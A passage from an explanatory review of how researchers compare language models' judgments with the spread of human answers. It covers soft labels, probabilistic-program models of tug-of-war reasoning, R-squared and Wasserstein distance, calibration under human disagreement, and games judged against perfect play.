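Soft labels may also be useful for training. Ying and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Peterson and colleagues, in which image classifiers trained on the full spread of human labels performed better on unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on the majority's label.

Besides the risk of copying human errors, the researchers acknowledge that collecting graded judgments is slow and expensive, and that people recruited online aren't a random sample of humanity. They also acknowledge that answers can vary because a question is badly worded and people read it in different ways. A model that reproduced that spread would be copying a flaw in the test. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate about whether the spread in such datasets reflects real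 uncertainty or just noise in the labelling.

Sample size is a further problem. The study's 2,685 responses average about ten per item, and only four for the ambiguous stories. If a population is split exactly in half, a sample of ten will divide 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Ten ratings can cast doubt on an official answer, but they give only a rough idea of the distribution. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses survey data in which some groups have only 15 respondents, so it resamples the human answers 1,000 times and reports how much the result varies.

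### Five guesses about a tug-of-war

In the third study, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In one story, four athletes compete in pairs. One of them, Peyton, has a different partner in each of three matches and loses all three. Participants answer eight questions about the story, such as where Peyton would rank in strength among 100 random athletes, how much effort Peyton put into the second match, and who would win a new match.

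People gave five guesses per question by clicking on a scale from 0 to 100. They could put all five in one place if they were sure, or divide them if they were torn between two possibilities.

In the first experiment, 78 people read a detailed account of how strength and effort (or, in biathlon, strength and shooting) decide a match. In the second, 80 people read a much briefer one. In the third, 20 people read brief accounts plus a remark written by another participant, for example that an athlete had just taken an energy drink.

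The researchers compared these guesses with three methods that all used the language model Llama-3.1-70B. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the third, it turned the story into a probabilistic program, a program that draws some of its quantities at random.

For a tug-of-war, such a program might draw each athlete's strength from a bell curve, draw their effort in each match, and let the team with the greater total pull win. The computer runs the program many times and discards every run whose results differ from those in the story. In most of the remaining runs Peyton is weak, and the spread of Peyton's strength across them is the system's answer. An added remark becomes another line of code, such as one in which an energy drink multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

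### Comparing averages and distributions

Wong and colleagues compared models with people in two ways. The first was $R^2$, the squared correlation between their average answers. If $h_i$ is the average human answer to question $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's, then

$$R^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)\right]^2}{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all questions. The result is 1 if the model's averages lie on a straight line when plotted against people's. That doesn't mean they are equal. If people average 20, 50 and 80 on three questions and a model averages 40, 50 and 60, $R^2$ is 1 although the model's answers are much too close to the middle. Because of the squaring, a model that averages 80, 50 and 20 also scores 1, so it is worth checking the direction as well.

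$R^2$ also ignores the spread of answers to each question. To compare that, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how far, on average, the earth must move to turn one pile into the other by the shortest route. For answers on a line,

$$W_1(P, Q) = \int \big|F_P(x) - F_Q(x)\big|\,dx$$

where $F_P(x)$ is the share of answers in distribution $P$ that are no higher than $x$, and $F_Q(x)$ is the same for $Q$. Lower is better, and identical distributions have a distance of 0.

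Suppose half the people answer 20 and half answer 80, while a model always answers 50. Both averages are 50, so a comparison of averages finds no difference. But every one of the model's answers would have to move 30 points to match the people's, half of them down and half up, so the Wasserstein distance is 30. Other models would compare with the same people as follows:

| Model's answers | Average | Wasserstein distance |
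|---|---|---|
| Half 20, half 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Half 25, half 75 | 50 | 5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 50 | 13 |
| Always 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Always 20 | 20 | 30 |

The last two rows show that the distance doesn't indicate what kind of mistake a model makes. A model that always answers 20 matches half the people exactly, but its distance is the same as that of a model that always answers 50, which matches nobody. The third row shows that a model can also score better by being vague. If it spreads its answers over the whole scale, as if guessing, it scores much better than a model that always gives the same answer as half the people.

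An alternative is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It doesn't depend on how far apart two answers are, so in this example answering 25 and 75 would get the worst possible score of 1, the same as always answering 50. It therefore suits options without an order, such as three cities. For ordered answers, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* prefers the Wasserstein distance because a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as a smaller difference than a move to "strongly disagree". Wong and colleagues used both and found similar results.

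$R^2$ and the distance are hard to interpret without knowing how well people match one another. The researchers therefore split the participants at random into two halves, compared the halves as if one were a model, and repeated this 1,000 times. Because even two groups from the same population won't agree perfectly, this split-half baseline estimates how closely a good model could be expected to match people.

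The baseline is somewhat lenient because each half is a small, noisy sample. The averages of the two halves typically differ from each other by twice as much as the whole group's average differs from the true population average. A model compared with the whole group can therefore be slightly wrong and still match people "as well as people match each other".

### Where the guesses fell

By both measures, the program-writing system generally matched people about as well as one half of the people matched the other half. It did better than Llama alone, with or without written reasoning, and its lead was largest in the third experiment, where the stories contained unexpected remarks. Its lead was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war. Psychologists have published tug-of-war problems like these, so Llama may have seen them in training, whereas the canoe-racing stories were new. The system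 had no clear lead for biathlon, perhaps because the participants didn't know the sport well.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The program-writing system saw example stories with programs for the other sports, while Llama on its own received only the instructions that people had seen. The system also had trouble with remarks about injuries that affect later matches until the researchers gave it a way to express the order of events. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and Wong and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better, both on their own and when writing the programs. The experiments are decent evidence that explicit programs help a model like this one imitate people's judgments, but weaker evidence for the larger claim that people build something like these programs in their heads.

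The distributions also differed in shape. Llama's guesses clustered around particular values, and it reacted too strongly to surprises. In one canoe-racing story, an athlete's teams usually lost but won once. People rated the athlete as weaker than average, while Llama rated the athlete as very strong and likely to beat the usual winners. People's guesses also clustered, but in more sensible places. The program-writing system's guesses were too smooth and uncertain compared with people's. The Wasserstein distance tends to penalize excess uncertainty less than clustering in the wrong place, as the evenly spread model in the table shows.

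Some of Llama's clustering may come from the method, because Llama wrote its five guesses in sequence with the earlier ones in its context, whereas each program supplied hundreds of separate draws. Wang and colleagues also report that language models give coarse probability estimates and favour common numbers such as 10% and 75%. A peak at 75 might therefore reflect a general tendency to write "75" rather than a firm judgment about an athlete.

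The problem of the Dress also limits this analysis, because the researchers pooled everyone's guesses for each question before measuring the distance. If everyone divides their guesses between 20 and 80, the pool looks the same as if half the people put all their guesses on 20 and the other half put all theirs on 80. Looking at each person's five guesses separately would distinguish these cases, but the pooled distance doesn't use that information.

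### Calibration when people disagree

When people disagree on an answer, calibration can penalise a model for correctly describing how their answers are divided. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed.

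The researchers imagined an oracle that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the human votes. If 60 of 100 people choose "supports", the oracle gives that answer a probability of 60%. The usual procedure takes the majority's answer as correct, so the oracle's most probable answer is always right. Its accuracy is 100% but its average confidence is 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the oracle, although it was right on only 74% of the pairs and its probabilities were far from the vote shares.

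The oracle could lower its ECE only by overstating how much people agree. This problem comes from scoring against the majority label, not from calibration itself. If each answer were scored against one randomly chosen person's vote, the answers the oracle gives 60% would be right 60% of the time, and it would be perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy would fall to 75%, the highest any system could reach with voters this divided.

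Baan and colleagues propose comparing each prediction directly with the human votes, using total variation distance. Adjusting the classifier's temperature, a common remedy for overconfidence, cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment produced fewer very bad matches, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. A random sample of 20 of the 100 votes came far closer to the full set than the classifier did, with or without the adjustment.

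The new measure only works with many votes per item. With one vote, the distance is just the gap between the model's probability and that vote, which isn't a proper scoring rule and can reward overconfidence. Most datasets have only a few votes per item, so few can support this test.

A model that perfectly matches the spread of human answers can still be wrong. If 70% of people believe a false statement, the model gives it a probability of 70%. This is useful for studying what people believe, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the statement is true.

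### One model is not a crowd

More recent work has repeated these comparisons with reasoning models. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 people rate each of 210 inferences from 0 to 100. For example, participants rated how likely traffic was to be largely unaffected, given that there was an accident on the highway. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each inference 30 times.

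The models' typical ratings were close to people's when people found an inference very likely or very unlikely. They matched much less well between those extremes, because the models rarely gave ratings near the middle. The models' ratings also almost never varied as much as people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 inferences. The human ratings were reliable. When 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the first group's. Using a new group also gives a stricter baseline than splitting the first group in half, because both samples keep their full size.

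When people's typical rating of an inference was near 50, meaning moderately likely, their individual ratings were always widely spread. A model that always answered 50 to such a question would match the typical rating but not the spread.

The models' lack of variety is easy to misjudge, however, because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people, and one person would presumably vary less than a group. Binz and Schulz faced the same problem when they asked whether GPT-3 counted as one participant or many. Ying and colleagues suggest modelling particular people or groups, each with consistent views, and then combining them. Centaur partly does this by predicting each person's next choice from their earlier ones.

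Comparing models with narrower groups of people doesn't by itself remove the difference. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares models with people in an experiment about affordable housing, using 18 combinations of respondent group and experimental condition. The average Wasserstein distance between Qwen and people was 0.721, compared with 0.147 between two matched samples of people. In all 18 cases, Qwen was further from people than the two human samples were from each other. Two other models, Phi and Gemma 3, gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases in their own comparison.

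Some tests of human-likeness even reward this uniformity. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) examines a test that draws one answer from the model and one from the human data, then compares how typical each is of people. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A model that always chooses A ties with the human answer 60% of the time and beats it the other 40%. The model therefore appears more human-like than real people, although it never gives the answers that 40% of them chose.

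*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about topics such as physical events, blame and other people's beliefs. The best model had an average $R^2$ of 0.59 on text experiments, compared with a split-half baseline of 0.93. On video experiments, the figures were 0.43 and 0.92. Larger and newer models did better, but the gains were much slower than on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

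Because repeated answers from the same model hardly varied, Wu and colleagues instead asked each model to state how the answers would be distributed. This avoids the mismatch between one model and many people, but it measures what the model knows about people. A model might correctly state that half of people answer 20 and half answer 80, and still answer 50 every time someone asks it the question. Such knowledge would be useful for predicting a survey, but it isn't evidence that the model itself reasons or hesitates as people do.

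### Closer to the right answer, further from people

The clearest conflict between truth and human judgment comes from *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used 121 variants of noughts and crosses, most of them new. In one, players win by getting four in a row on a 10 by 10 board, but diagonals don't count. About 20 people judged each game without playing it, estimating the first player's chance of winning and the chance of a draw. Each model made the same estimates 20 times for each game. The researchers combined the two estimates into the first player's expected payoff, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

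For 78 of the games, they could also estimate the payoff under perfect play:

| Who estimated the payoff | $R^2$ with perfect play | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| People | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The human judgments and the Intuitive Gamer come from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The Intuitive Gamer is a program that imitates a beginner by simulating play without looking far ahead.

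From GPT-4 to o3, OpenAI's models came closer both to perfect play and to people's estimates. GPT-5 was closer still to perfect play, but it matched people less well than o3 did. Some such reversal is unavoidable as models approach perfect play, because a model that estimated every payoff perfectly would have an $R^2$ of only 0.62 with people on these games. Across all 121 games, two halves of the human group matched each other with an $R^2$ of 0.82.

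GPT-5's poorer match with people may come from how it interpreted the instructions rather than from a failure to understand people. The instructions asked for the result if both players "play reasonably", which a strong model may take to mean nearly perfect play, while a beginner thinks of ordinary players. But the researchers found it harder to make GPT-5 answer like a beginner than to push o3 towards perfect play, so the wording may not fully explain the poorer match.

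People and models also rated how much fun each game would be, a question with no correct answer. Reasoning models' ratings were generally closer to people's than those of models that answered directly, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer. For one game, people's ratings had two separate peaks because one group expected to enjoy it and another didn't. Most models didn't reproduce this split. GPT-5 was among the few that did, although its payoff estimates had moved away from people's.
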